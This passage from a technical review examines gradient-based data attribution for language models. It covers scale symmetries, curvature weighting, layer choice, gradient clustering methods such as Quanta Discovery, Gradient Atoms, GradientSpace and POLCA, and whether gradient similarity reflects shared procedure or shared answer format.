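| 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | (2, 0, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.5) | 0.06 |
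| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 2) | (0, 0.5, 2) | 0.94 |

In general, the cosine is c⁴/(c⁴ + 1), so choosing *c* can give any value between 0 and 1 for the same two predictions of the same function. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (*The Loss Kernel*, 2025) likewise warn that such symmetries can make the size of a gradient meaningless on its own.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tested how gradients in trained transformers change when the weights are rescaled without changing the output. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so multiplying one by *c* and dividing the other by *c* leaves the output unchanged. The same holds for its value and output matrices. Kim rescaled single layers of language classifiers in 66 tests, using different factors for different heads. No predicted label changed,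 but typically only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still among the top three afterwards. Comparisons between examples also changed. Under a rule that shortens any example's gradient above a fixed length, rescaling changed whether the gradient was shortened for a median of 20.8% of examples.

Kim chose these factors, and paired matrices in released models are closer in size. In eight public models, the factors needed to make paired matrices equal in size were between 0.837 and 1.077. A factor in that range would keep the cosine in the invented network between 0.33 and 0.57, so rescaling could still change the conclusion for someone who uses 0.5 as a threshold. Some methods for compressing models also deliberately rescale paired weights.

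One of Kim's remedies is to balance each pair of matrices to equal size before measuring, which made the selected heads identical in every test. In the invented network, balancing always gives a cosine of 1/3. This value is reproducible, but it still follows from a convention about scale rather than from what the network computes.

### Why curvature weighting helps and damping hurts

Weighting by the inverse curvature removes the dependence on scale without such a convention. If a parameter becomes *c* times as large and the rest of the network compensates, each gradient for it is divided by *c* and the curvature by *c*². An influence score multiplies two gradients and divides by the curvature, so the factors of *c* cancel. They no longer cancel exactly when a damping constant λ is added to the curvature, because λ does not change with *c*. For example, if both gradients and the curvature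 equal 1 at *c* = 1, and λ = 0.1, the score falls from 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 at *c* = 1 to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1) = 0.09 at *c* = 10.

The invented network shows the same effect. Here (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the whole training set, the curvature is Gauss-Newton, and the results are scaled so that each example scores 1 with itself. Without damping, the weighted cosine is 0 for every *c*. With a damping of 0.5, it is 0.01, 0.20 and 0.63 for the three values of *c* in the table. It approaches the plain cosine as damping increases.

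Three parameters determine only two outputs here, so the curvature matrix has no ordinary inverse. The undamped result uses a generalised inverse, which leaves out the redundant direction. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) covers this situation for training steps weighted by inverse curvature. With redundant parameters, the parameter changes in a step still depend on how the model is parametrised, but their effect on the model does not. An influence score measures an effect on the model's loss, so it does not depend on the parametrisation either.

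In practice, some damping nearly always remains. For example, the library *dattri-LLM* (2026) uses a damping of 0.001 with EK-FAC in its demonstrations. EK-FAC also only approximates the curvature, so a rescaling might not cancel exactly even without damping.

An invariant score doesn't necessarily measure shared mechanism, either. The weighted cosine of 0 in the invented network means the model can fit the two targets independently, even though both predictions depend on the same neuron.

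### Tables that record token identity

Language models begin with an embedding table, which holds one row of parameters for each token in the vocabulary. A text uses only the rows of its own tokens, so only those rows have a nonzero gradient. In the factorisation, each token's activation is a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the activations of two different tokens have a cosine of 0. The dot product of two texts' gradients over the whole table is therefore a sum over the tokens that both texts contain.

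*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) proposed restricting TracIn to the rows of this table. Its examples show that the resulting scores reflect more than the number of shared words, because the error signal has passed back through all the later layers. In one task, a model judges whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. For two pairs that both used "not" as a plain negation and had the same label, the gradients for "not" had a dot product of 0.34. The dot product was −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when "not" occurred in "not only".

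Texts with no ordinary words in common can still have nonzero gradient similarity over the embedding table, because many models add the same start and end tokens to every text. But if two texts use different words in the same way, the table's gradients can reflect this only through such shared tokens. A high similarity over the embedding table is therefore partly due to shared vocabulary.

The output table has the corresponding problem with answers. It turns the final activations, *h*, into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution and Valuation* (2026) gives the error signal at this point as the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability.

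Suppose a model with four possible tokens gives each a probability of 0.25. If the correct token is the first, the errors are (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and if it is the second, they are (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25). The cosine between these lists is −0.33, so the gradients of the two predictions partly oppose each other even if their final activations are identical. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the cosine would be almost 0. The output-table gradients for continuing "3, 4, 5" with "6" and "13, 14, 15" with "16" can therefore look unrelated even if the model counts in both cases. Two unrelated questions with the answer "6" can also have similar gradients there.

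### First, middle or last layers

Computing gradients for only some layers saves memory, and researchers long favoured the last layer. Yeh and colleagues argued against this choice because of *cancellation*. A parameter may hardly change during training even though many samples have large gradients for it, because their opposing updates cancel out. Each of those samples then receives a large score through a parameter that did little to improve the model.

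Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, are an extreme case because each acts like a weight whose activation is always 1, so every example shares that activation. In a small news classifier, 102 biases contributed about as much total gradient length as all the other weights outside the embedding table, but the biases moved only 0.74 during training, compared with 4.37 for those weights. To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues deleted a test example's top proponents and retrained. The output for the correct class fell by 0.036 on average when the scores included biases, and by 0.065 when they did not.

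In the same classifier, the average cosine between the gradients of two test examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.075, 0.21 and 0.23 in the last. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to examples sharing more of their logic in later layers, but a common background feature would also raise the average cosine. A cosine of 0.23 is ordinary in the last layer and well above average in the first, so the two layers need different thresholds.

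In deletion tests on larger models, attribution worked better with gradients from the embedding layer. The results table shows the average change in the output for the correct class after removing the top proponents, and more negative is better. The method in the middle column replaces activation similarity with a measure of word overlap.

| Task | Last layer | Word overlap times errors | Embedding table |
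|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |

Shared words account for much of the advantage over the last layer for toxic comments. For the sentence pairs, word overlap barely helped, so the gradients must have contributed something else. The embedding result for that task uses only the ten input positions with the largest gradients in each text.

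Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, disputed both the recommendation and the reason for it. They put wrong labels into the training data of eight language tasks, fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of samples with the worst scores, and retrained. The correlation between a layer's cancellation and accuracy after filtering was weak, between −0.3 and 0.3. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best. The final classification layer was generally the worst, as Yeh and colleagues would expect.

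They also prove that parameters with strong cancellation can improve the scores. For example, suppose a correctly labelled sample has a gradient of 5 for some parameter and a mislabelled one has −5. The two gradients cancel completely, so the parameter doesn't move. But if the test gradient is 1, the parameter gives the samples scores of 5 and −5, which separates them perfectly.

No layer has been shown to be best for every purpose. With the plain dot product, the embedding table worked best in the smallest model, and no layer in Llama-3.2-1B beat removing samples at random. The method of combining scores also mattered. When each validation example voted on which samples to remove, instead of contributing to an average, the dot product on the final layer of Mistral 7B rose from 12th place to joint first. The two studies also differed in aim, since Yeh and colleagues looked for samples that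 affected one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for samples that harmed performance in general.

Hinterleitner and colleagues reached yet another result when they repeated their paraphrase-matching test with one type of matrix at a time, averaging the accuracy over all layers. On answers that the model wrote itself, where the full gradient had barely beaten guessing, some types did a little better and others a little worse:

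| Parameters | Accuracy with the model's own answers |
|---|---|
| MLP gate matrices | 25.6% |
| Attention query matrices | 25.5% |
| Embedding table | 23.1% |
| Full gradient | 21.8% |
| Attention key matrices | 20.8% |
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| Attention value matrices | 19.8% |

Early and late layers did best, and the middle layers did worst. The value matrices did no better than guessing here, but they were the most useful for finding mislabelled samples in Vitel and Chhabra's experiments. This may be because identifying a particular text depends on its exact words, which have the most direct effect near the input and output, while spotting a wrong label depends more on meaning.

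Hinterleitner and colleagues then built a subset of matrices by repeatedly adding the one that most improved accuracy. With less than 5% of the parameters, the subset reached 99.8% accuracy on full paraphrases, slightly more than the full gradient. On the model's own answers, the best subset reached about 36%, which is probably optimistic because the matrices were chosen for their accuracy on the same retrieval task. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly on full paraphrases with 1% of the numbers, so it also had the full gradient's weaknesses.

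### Small gradients on solved examples

The factorisation also explains why a model's most confident correct predictions produce such small gradients. At the output table, the length of the gradient for one token is the length of the error signal times the length of the final activations. If the correct token has probability 0.1 and a single wrong token has the other 0.9, the errors are −0.9 and 0.9, and the error signal has length 1.27. If the correct token has probability 0.99 and the wrong one has 0.01, the length is 0.014, about 90 times smaller. Earlier layers receive error signals derived from this one, so their gradients usually shrink as well.

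Solved examples have tiny gradients, so they contribute little to dot products. Cosine similarity normalizes gradient length, which magnifies whatever is left in a tiny gradient, including numerical noise and the effect of which wrong token happens to have the remaining probability.

The gradient of a whole text comes mainly from the tokens that the model still finds hard to predict. Suppose two texts each contain an answer that the model produces by the same mechanism, and the gradients for the two answers are identical. Each text also contains a different rare name, which the model predicts with a probability of 0.1 and whose gradient is unrelated to the others. When the model also gives each answer a probability of 0.1, the names and answers have equally long gradients, and the cosine between the texts' gradients is 0.5. Once the model gives each answer a probability of 0.99, the cosine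 falls to about 0.0001 because the comparison is now almost entirely between the two unrelated names, even though the shared mechanism may have become more reliable.

Measuring only the answer tokens excludes the names, but the answers' own gradients are still tiny. Charpiat and colleagues avoid the shrinking error by using the gradient of the output instead of the loss. In a language model, one could use the gradient of the correct token's raw score, which does not vanish just because the model is confident. This gradient omits the part of the computation that lowers the scores of wrong answers. The gradient of the difference between two tokens' scores would include it.

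## Grouping predictions by gradient to find shared skills

Two gradients can have a high cosine similarity for many reasons besides a shared mechanism. Over thousands of predictions, accidental agreements might matter less, and groups of predictions that depend on the same skill might become visible. Michaud and colleagues looked for such groups with a method they called Quanta Discovery from Gradients, which uses cosine similarity as a proxy for mechanistic similarity.

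### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

The method was meant to test a theory of why language models' average loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as the models grow. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called *quanta*, and either has a given quantum or lacks it. Larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most frequently useful ones, and many small jumps average out to a smooth curve. For the Pythia models, the observed curve implied that the use of quanta should fall with rank *k* as *k* to the power −1.08, so the tenth most used quantum would be needed about a twelfth as often as the first. Checking this requires a list of quanta and a count of the model's predictions that use each one.

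Michaud and colleagues get this list from gradients. Their intuition is that predictions using the same module have similar gradients for its parameters. A prediction's gradient may be near zero for the parameters of irrelevant modules, so the gradients of predictions using different modules may not overlap.

Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding and output tables. They took 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and used only tokens with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 0.905. They did this because a model may have no mechanism for a token it predicts badly, and because they expected easy tokens to depend on a single quantum more often. They also excluded tokens that completed a three-token phrase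 from earlier in the same text, because such copying is very common and the method had trouble grouping copied tokens together in early experiments.

They then computed the gradient of the loss on each token. They left out the embedding and output tables, which may reflect the input and output more than the computation between them, and the normalisation layers, which had been less informative in toy experiments. After scaling every gradient to length one, they converted the cosines into *angular similarities*:

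angular similarity = 1 − (angle between the two gradients) / 180°

Angular similarity is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 0 for opposite ones. For example, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° and an angular similarity of 0.67.

The last step is *spectral clustering*, which treats each similarity as the strength of a connection between two tokens. It gives every token a few coordinates that place strongly connected tokens close together, then uses these coordinates to divide the tokens into a preset number of clusters, here 400. Every token goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

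Unrelated tokens have a similarity of about 0.5. How easily the method detects a cluster depends roughly on the number of tokens in it times the amount by which their average similarity exceeds this baseline. For example, 100 tokens with an average similarity of 0.6 would score 100 × 0.1 = 10, and 10 tokens with an average of 0.8 would score 10 × 0.3 = 3. The method therefore detects large, loose clusters more easily than small, tight ones.

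### What the clusters contained

Most clusters consisted of predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues read through the clusters and found that the predictions in each usually also shared a coherent reason. They repeated the analysis on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, where one cluster contained commas after phrases such as "One day" and another contained opening quotation marks in dialogue.

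Some clusters had more varied answers. In the Pythia model, one cluster contained continuations of number sequences, with different numbers as the correct tokens. In the story model, another contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, such as "sunflower" and "wagon". These clusters are better evidence for the method, because a shared answer cannot explain them.

The answer still influences the gradients when the output table is left out. The error signal entering the last layer is a combination of the output table's rows, mainly the difference between the correct token's row and those of the most likely alternatives. Backpropagation passes transformed versions of this signal to all earlier layers. Because layer gradients factorise, two predictions of the same token tend to have similar gradients throughout the network, which may be why so many clusters have only one answer.

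The same effect could explain the trouble with copying. An induction head can copy "Smith" in one text and "blue" in another by the same mechanism, but the error signals differ because the answers are different. Excluding copying made the clusters more diverse, but it also removed a natural test of the method, since copying is one of the best understood shared mechanisms in language models.

Michaud and colleagues describe the method as "neither very principled nor scalable". The clusters provide examples of skills to study but do not explain how the model performs them. The theory also does not determine how many clusters to use, so they tried many values, plotted cluster size against rank on logarithmic scales for each, and measured the slope of the curves' combined outer edge. The slope was about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and regard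 the result as roughly compatible with their theory.

### A test with known skills

Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on *multitask sparse parity*, an artificial task with known skills. Each input is a string of 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. Each control bit selects a subtask, which is to determine whether three particular task bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A subtask's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.4. The researchers trained a small network with one hidden layer and computed gradients for 10,000 inputs that it classified almost perfectly.

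Pairs of inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than pairs from different subtasks. This is the best direct support for the method, because the subtasks were defined without using gradients. Inputs from the same subtask also share a control bit, which could have produced some of the similarity. However, the bit's direct effect in the first layer is small. A typical input has about 50 task bits on, and two inputs share about 25 of them. Sharing the control bit as well raises the cosine between the inputs only from 25/51 = 0.49 to 26/51 = 0.51. Most of the difference in gradient similarity probably comes from the hidden neurons.

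The clusters reproduced the frequencies of the subtasks less well. Their sizes gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of −1.4, so a tenfold increase in rank made a cluster about 13 times smaller instead of 25 times. The frequencies are hard to recover from this sample because the most common subtask should supply about 3,450 of the 10,000 inputs, the hundredth about five, and the last less than one on average. If clustering the language model's gradients also made the slope too shallow, the true slope would be steeper than the measured −1.24 and further from the theory's prediction.

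A simulation by Michaud and colleagues suggests that the signal in the language model may be weak. They generated artificial gradients by giving each subtask a random average gradient and adding noise for each member. The resulting curves looked most like the language model's when the noise was twice as large as the typical entry of the averages. At that noise level, two members of the same subtask have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, which is an angular similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for members of different subtasks. With 10,000 tokens, this difference can still produce clusters, but the similarity of a single pair is very weak evidence of whether the two tokens share a subtask.

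### One skill per prediction

Putting each token in one cluster assumes that predicting it depends on one skill, or quantum. Michaud and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and their data are evidence against it. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. If a token needed a single quantum, its loss should drop once, at the size where models acquire that quantum. Some tokens showed this pattern, but for most, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens *polygenic*, after traits that depend on many genes. They also acknowledge that learning may be gradual, with no separate quanta.

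Suppose that skills have perpendicular gradients of equal length, and that a prediction's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the skills it uses. A prediction that uses counting and punctuation then has a cosine of 0.71 with both a pure counting prediction and a pure punctuation prediction. Clustering has to group it with one of them, which hides its relation to the other. Two predictions that each use ten skills and share only counting have a cosine of just 0.1.

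### Separate parameters for each skill

The other assumption is that different skills use different parameters. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using a version of sparse parity in which several control bits can be on at once and the network must find the combined parity of all the task bits they select. They trained networks on two families of subtasks that used different task bits, then removed the neurons that mattered least for the first family's combined subtask. Training the networks further on that subtask, too briefly to learn it from scratch, restored the lost accuracy.

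If the two families had separate neurons, this procedure should have destroyed the network's ability to do the second family's combined subtask, but often the network could recover some performance on that subtask too. The degree of entanglement depended strongly on the random seed, and in some networks the two families were separate enough for the removal to work as intended. Additional training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero separated the families much more cleanly, so the task did not require the entanglement.

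They found no clear separation in a language model either. They used gradients to estimate which MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B mattered least for predicting Python code, then removed those neurons. After a moderate amount of retraining on Python, the model performed no better than one with randomly chosen neurons removed. This is weaker evidence about individual skills, because writing Python involves many of them and retraining can repair damage. They note that a more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might do better.

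*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests why skills may separate in the original sparse parity task. Nothing in the network's design keeps the skills apart, but they may become effectively independent when their frequencies follow a power law, because parameters useful for a common skill change much faster than those useful for a rare one. The network then learns the skills in stages, with little interaction between them. If this explanation is right, the sparse parity test was unusually favourable to gradient clustering.

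Gradients can distinguish two skills even when both use the same parameters, because the cosine compares the gradients' directions. If two skills have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), each uses its own parameter and the cosine is 0. The cosine is also 0 for (1, 1) and (1, −1), where both skills use both parameters, so a low cosine doesn't show that two skills use separate modules. Different skills can also have gradients that point in similar directions, such as (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), whose cosine is 0.95, so a high cosine doesn't show that two skills are the same.

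A model may use several mechanisms even for a single task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits, penalising overlap with those already found. On common benchmark tasks, this produced several sparse circuits that each reproduced the model's behaviour but shared little structure. If such alternatives are common, a prediction's gradient combines contributions from all of them, and whether two predictions "share a circuit" depends partly on which circuits a researcher happens to find.

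### Gradient Atoms

If each example can belong to several groups, we don't have to assume that each prediction uses only one skill. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) allows this by describing the gradient of each training document as a sum of a few shared directions, called *atoms*. For instance, the gradient of a document that answers an arithmetic question in a bulleted list could combine one atom for arithmetic and another for bullets.

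Rosser used Google's Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. This changed 2.2 million added parameters in 136 small matrices. For each document, Rosser took the gradient's components along 50 EK-FAC directions per matrix and divided each one by the square root of the curvature in that direction. The dot product of two rescaled gradients equals the curvature-weighted dot product in the influence function, limited to the directions kept. An algorithm then searched for 500 atoms that could reconstruct all the documents' gradients, with a penalty for using many atoms per document. At the chosen penalty, a typical atom contributed to about 100 documents.

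Rosser measured each atom's *coherence*, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Of the 500 atoms, five had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the others to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to trivia questions with one-word or numeric answers (0.73), grammar editing (0.67), yes/no or true/false questions (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64), and sorting items into categories (0.61).

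Rosser concludes that the atoms capture types of task rather than topics, and that gradients are organised around shared computational strategies. The documents support the first conclusion better than the second. Coherence is the cosine similarity between gradients, so a high value shows that the documents have similar gradients but is not independent evidence that the model processes them in the same way. Many of the 50 most coherent atoms also correspond to answer formats, including short trivia answers, yes/no answers, single named examples, short phrases, bulleted lists, numbered lists and requests to "Please provide the input". Short answers drawn from a small set of words would have similar gradients even if the model reached them in different ways. The atoms for grammar editing and sentence transformation are harder to explain by format alone.

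The number of atoms doesn't equal the number of skills, since grammar correction appears three times among the top 50 atoms and code generation five times. Rosser suggests that these repeats may be finer subtypes, such as corrections to sentences of different complexity.

Rosser also converted five atoms back into changes to the model's parameters and added or subtracted them at several strengths. Rosser then used simple text-matching rules to check the responses to 100 questions per atom. The table shows the share of responses that matched the rule, first in the unmodified model and then at the settings with the highest and lowest shares.

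| Atom | Coherence | Unmodified | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The bulleted-list atom gives control over a behaviour that nobody had specified in advance. However, the rules detect formatting, as Rosser acknowledges. A response counted as code if it contained a marked code block, and as a bulleted list if at least two lines began with a bullet. The most coherent atom in the table had a much smaller positive effect than the bulleted-list atom, so coherence was a poor predictor of how much an atom could strengthen its behaviour.

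Some of the reductions may reflect damage to the model. Strong changes along the yes/no atom made its responses incoherent, and changes along the missing-input atom made it answer "Okay." instead of asking for the input. Rosser compared the modified models with the unmodified one, but not with models given random changes of the same size.

Even a clear steering result would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A step against the shared gradient of a group of documents makes similar responses more likely by definition. If the documents all contain bulleted lists, the model should write more bulleted lists, whatever mechanisms it uses for their content.

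### Clusters that improve training

Other researchers group examples by gradient to improve training. When examples have conflicting gradients, a step that helps one can undo progress on another. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) divided fine-tuning data into clusters of examples with similar gradients, trained a separate LoRA adapter on each, and trained a small classifier to choose an adapter for each new prompt. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B with different ways of dividing the data. The first column is for a mixture of finance, creative writing, code and mathematics, and the other two are for mathematics benchmarks.

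| Division of the training data | Mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one adapter | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| Random clusters | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| Clusters by text embedding | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| Clusters by compressed gradient (ELREA, an earlier method) | 56.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| Clusters by full gradient (GradientSpace) | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Gradient clusters were clearly useful here, especially on MATH. Gradient similarity measures whether training on one example helps with another, so we would expect this result even if the examples share no mechanism.

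Sridharan and colleagues describe the clusters as latent skills. Some clusters span more than one of the four sources. One has "function", "return" and "price" among its most distinctive words, which suggests a mixture of code and finance. Others look more like kinds of text than skills. One has the words "Lily", "mom" and "once" from children's stories, and another has LaTeX commands such as "frac" and "sqrt".

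The text of a prompt is almost enough to predict its cluster. The classifier received only this text, without any gradients, and chose the right adapter 99.4% of the time. Even comparing the prompt's embedding with the average text embedding of each cluster was right 95.1% of the time. Sridharan and colleagues had found little correlation between embedding similarity and gradient similarity, but they compared 500 pairs of sentences rather than whole clusters. The clusters may still reflect shared mechanisms, because prompts that need different computations usually also look different, but they provide little evidence of mechanism beyond what one could guess from the prompts.

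Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, reported even closer agreement between gradient clusters and known labels. They wanted to make a model use a wider range of approaches when it attempts the same problem many times. In one experiment, they collected solutions to mathematics problems from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and clustered the solutions by their gradients in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The clusters matched the known labels with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of solutions in a cluster that belong there with the share of all solutions belonging there that the cluster contains.

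The labels recorded which of the two models had written each solution. Rosser cites this score as confirmation that gradient clustering recovers "functional groupings", but a solution's wording, length and layout reveal which model wrote it. The two models can use the same mathematics, and either can use different mathematics in different solutions. The result shows that gradients are very sensitive to whatever distinguishes the two models' solutions, which could be a problem for anyone who wants to group solutions by method.

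Wu and colleagues also used Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their training data contained solutions by depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts as far as it goes, and by breadth-first search, which tries many first steps before going deeper. They used the known labels for the two procedures and did not test whether gradients would recover them. Such a test would have come closer to testing for shared procedure, although the two kinds of search also look different as text.

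### Clustering by response

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with a shorter list of numbers called *susceptibilities*, one for each attention head. The method samples many slightly altered versions of a trained model's parameters. For each token, it measures the covariance across these samples between a quantity tied to one head and the loss on that token. To first order, the result describes how the head would respond if the token became slightly more common in its context in the training data.

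They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. Their clustering algorithm looked for groups with many internal connections and few external ones. Unlike the spectral clustering of Michaud and colleagues, it could leave tokens unassigned. The algorithm found 510 clusters. Several clusters separated different uses of one token, such as an asterisk for multiplication from an asterisk for emphasis, or "00" in a time from "00" in a hexadecimal number. Others combined different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

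This looks like an improvement on clusters that mostly share one answer, but Gordon and colleagues could not compare the two methods directly because Michaud and colleagues had not published all their clusters. Single-token clusters were still common, and made up seven of the twelve that Gordon and colleagues chose as examples. Many of the others have an obvious cue in the text just before the token. For example, one cluster contained the variable names "h", "u" and "y" following a multiplication sign.

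Two checks suggest that the clusters are more than products of the algorithm. About half of them (259) matched features in the larger Pythia-70M found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks activations into simpler components. The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random groups did not. Both checks are compatible with a modest interpretation, that several methods and models respond to the same patterns in the data. Gordon and colleagues' theory supports this interpretation, since it predicts that tokens will cluster if they follow their contexts for similar reasons in the data and the model is sensitive to those reasons. Two tokens could meet these conditions even if the model used a different mechanism for each.

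### Clustering by what was learned together

A finished model's gradients reveal little about how it acquired a skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead grouped predictions by when their loss fell during training. Their method, POLCA, divides each fall in loss among directions in parameter space. To first order,

change in loss due to one direction = (slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

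POLCA adds a correction for curvature and chooses its directions from those with the greatest curvature at successive checkpoints. It then clusters the loss curves separately for each direction, so a prediction can belong to several clusters.

Suppose training moves a model along one direction early on and along another direction later. The loss on prediction X falls both times, the loss on Y falls only early, and the loss on Z falls only late. The three total loss curves differ, but X's curve matches Y's along the first direction and Z's along the second, so POLCA can detect both relations.

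Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the predictions by digit position but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the best cluster for carrying, only 51% of the predictions needed a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA. Carrying is a better test than teacher identity or answer format because it is a step in the procedure, and the answer digit alone doesn't show whether the model had to carry, except in the thousands place. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA because it forms clusters in many directions and the score counts only the best one.

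In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the clusters mostly corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The labelling procedure relied on parts of speech and the few preceding tokens, so it was bound to favour such patterns. POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues hypothesise that gradients shared between examples lead training towards shared solutions, which generalise because many examples have them in common. This might be why examples learned together come to share a circuit. They report that the hypothesis can explain how circuits emerge in language models.

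Such an effect is plausible even when cosines are low. Suppose 100 examples have gradients with a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, with the individual parts all perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The cosine between any two gradients is only 0.1. But when training averages the 100 gradients, the common part keeps its length of 1, while the individual parts shrink to a combined length of 0.3. The average step therefore mainly improves what the examples have in common.

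The hypothesis is about gradients during training. Examples that share a circuit may not have similar gradients afterwards, because the part of the gradient they have in common shrinks once the circuit works, as gradients do for other solved predictions.

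## Telling shared procedure from shared wording and format

Many of the gradient clusters and atoms described so far group examples that share both a type of task and an answer format. Ordinary data rarely shows which of the two made the gradients similar. For example, tests of factual knowledge are usually multiple choice, so questions from two such tests would have similar gradients whether the gradients reflected the knowledge or the format.

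### The dispute over LESS

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use a few examples of a target skill to search a large pool of instructions and answers for training samples that would improve it. They first fine-tune a model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and save a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, they compute the gradient of the loss on the target examples and the update that the Adam optimiser would make for each candidate. A candidate's score is the cosine between the two, weighted by the learning rate and summed over checkpoints, so LESS is a version of TracIn adapted to Adam. They then train on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

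The pool contained about 270,000 samples. The targets were MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; TydiQA, a set of questions about passages in nine languages; and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks that the model answers by writing out its steps. The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores after training on 5% subsets of the pool chosen in different ways.

| Target | Random | Word overlap (BM25) | Hidden-state similarity | LESS |
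|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that exercises the reasoning skills the target needs. Their main example is a Bengali TydiQA question about when Bengal was divided, whose answer is "1905". Word overlap and hidden-state similarity both retrieved Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, whereas LESS retrieved an English question about a passage on quantum computers. This shows that LESS does not simply match languages. But the answer to the English question is also a year, "1998", so the two examples share a layout and a type of answer as well as a skill.

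Two other results in the same paper are consistent with gradients matching on wording or format rather than procedure. For MMLU, LESS chose mostly from FLAN V2, which Xia and colleagues find intuitive because MMLU is mostly multiple choice. They also used small Pythia models to choose data for TydiQA. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, scored zero on TydiQA even after fine-tuning, yet a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the data it chose scored 17.7, compared with 14.9 for random data. A model that can't do a task has no working mechanism for it, so any benefit must come from something else the gradients have in common. The evidence is weak, because each result comes from one run and the gains for three other Pythia models were between 0 and 0.9 points. Data chosen by a 1-billion-parameter model raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score to 32.6.

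### Varying the task and the format independently

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two explanations by experiment. They took questions from five benchmarks: general knowledge (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and predicting the output of code (CRUXEval). They then rewrote each benchmark's questions so that the answers took seven formats, which fall into three classes:

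| Class | Formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False; Yes/No |
| Choice among four options | A–D; 1–4; W–Z; a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a notation for labelled data |

This gave 35 datasets, and Kim and colleagues computed gradients for 64 examples from each. They computed the loss only on the answer tokens and left the embedding and output tables, which record token identity, out of the gradients. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 4,096 pairs of examples and corrected the average for noise.

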